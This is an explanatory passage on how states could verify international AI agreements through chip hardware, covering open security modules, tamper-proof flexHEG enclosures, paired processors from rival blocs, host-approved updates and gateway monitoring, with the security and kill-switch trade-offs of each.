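Aarne and Petrie doubt that ordinary commercial chips are secure enough for agreements between rival states, because companies rush products to market and buyers cannot easily judge their security. They would rather start from open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security modules, and seL4, an operating-system core that its developers have mathematically proved correct.

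An open module is useful only if it controls the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a vendor could include one as a decoy while other circuits did the work. Reviewers would therefore have to trace its connections to the rest of the accelerator, whose design is mostly secret. The paper also argues that disclosure might harm vendors less than they fear, since thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading chip designs.

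Outsiders can also miss a subtle weakness in a published design. To address this, Aarne and Petrie propose joint design, in which partners who distrust one another have to justify every choice. A partner proposing the random-number generator Dual_EC, for example, would have had to explain why anyone should prefer it when it was slower and less random than the alternatives.

The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the tamper-proof enclosure whose own processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. The device would erase its keys if anyone broke in. The design addresses the exporter's opposite worry, that a host with full access could falsify reports.

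The host, however, would have to inspect the parts before anyone sealed them, or lose some finished devices to inspection. Aarne and Petrie would have each bloc of countries keep a representative in the factory. The manufacturing machines could be set up to produce a different design only with an international official's approval, and someone other than the manufacturer would test what they produce. The proposal also includes physically examining some finished devices from a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000.

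Such oversight would be expensive, but more realistic than relying on microscopes alone. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known ways to protect chip production and concludes that no single one is enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to five years. Research funding has been small by the industry's standards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 137 accelerators at $30,000 each.

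### Separate devices from rival countries

If two blocs cannot agree on one design, each could build its own processor to the same specification. Both processors would process every message, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Suppose the correct report is 0110, and a rigged processor changes the last bit to produce 0111. The other processor still produces 0110, so the device locks and does not send the message. This works only if the specification allows only one correct output for each input, which rules out signatures in which each processor chooses its own random value.

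A third country could rely on the pair without trusting either bloc, provided the blocs did not collude. That might suit a host in Southeast Asia that buys American chips and distrusts both Washington and Beijing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Somebody still has to build the part that compares the outputs, and they propose protecting it with nested enclosures from different blocs.

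The lock creates a new danger, because either of the two foreign blocs can stop the accelerator by making its processor give a wrong answer. For a hospital, this kill switch could be worse than a small leak. The host could reduce the danger by letting the device block only the disputed report while the accelerator keeps working.

### Updates that need the host's signature

Chips with secure boot, a common security feature, start only with software that carries an approved signature, normally the vendor's. A chip could instead demand two signatures, and an update would then go through these steps:

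1. The vendor signs the update and gives the host its source code.
2. The host's engineers review the code and, as Huawei's British inspectors tried to do, rebuild it to confirm that it matches the delivered file.
3. The host adds its own signature.
4. The chip checks both signatures before it installs the update.

A government could still force the vendor to write a malicious update, but the vendor could not install it alone. OpenTitan already lets a chip's owner control the signing key for part of its software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests that if nobody trusts the vendor, the parties could revoke its key and give the signing authority to someone else.

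The signature check can be trusted only if the circuits and the first program that perform it can be trusted. The factory usually fixes that program permanently in the chip, and a malicious version could report a false hash of itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that inspectors may have to photograph the memory that holds the program. Host approval therefore depends on first knowing that the chip matches a design with no malicious features.

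A right to refuse updates also does little for a host if refusal stops the chip. The device proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could require an update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. This keeps security repairs current, but whoever controls the updates could shut down the chips of a host that rejected one. The proposal leaves open whether the chip's owner, a group of states or someone else would have that control. Aarne and Petrie discuss having the device fall back on a baseline set of rules, which might let the host keep using its chips while the parties argued.

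Even with a veto over updates, the host could not make the exporter accept reports from old software. It would also have to review updates quickly, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until the fix is installed. A ministry that took three months to review each update might expose itself to ordinary criminals while trying to keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

### Checks that need no trusted chip

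The host-run gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed avoids many of these problems, because each side supplies the processors it relies on and monitors the other side's processors through optical splitters. A splitter is passive and has no software or circuits in which to hide a backdoor.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach with equipment that operators could add to existing data centres. Guards and inspectors would check that the devices are correctly installed and wired, but would not need to examine the silicon in depth. The system could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines special-purpose checking hardware with a data centre, verified by both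 sides, that can run tests without exposing private data.

A sound gateway is the most practical way for the ministry to protect its records in the near term. An altered chip or a malicious update can steal data only if it can send the data out, so the gateway makes both less dangerous. The ministry could own the gateway and buy the parts from countries it has no dispute with.

A gateway protects much less against sabotage, because a rigged accelerator could give wrong answers or stop on a date set at the factory without receiving any message from abroad. The ministry could catch some wrong answers by rerunning a sample on another company's hardware. To keep its hospitals running through a shutdown, it would need enough spare computing power from a different supplier.
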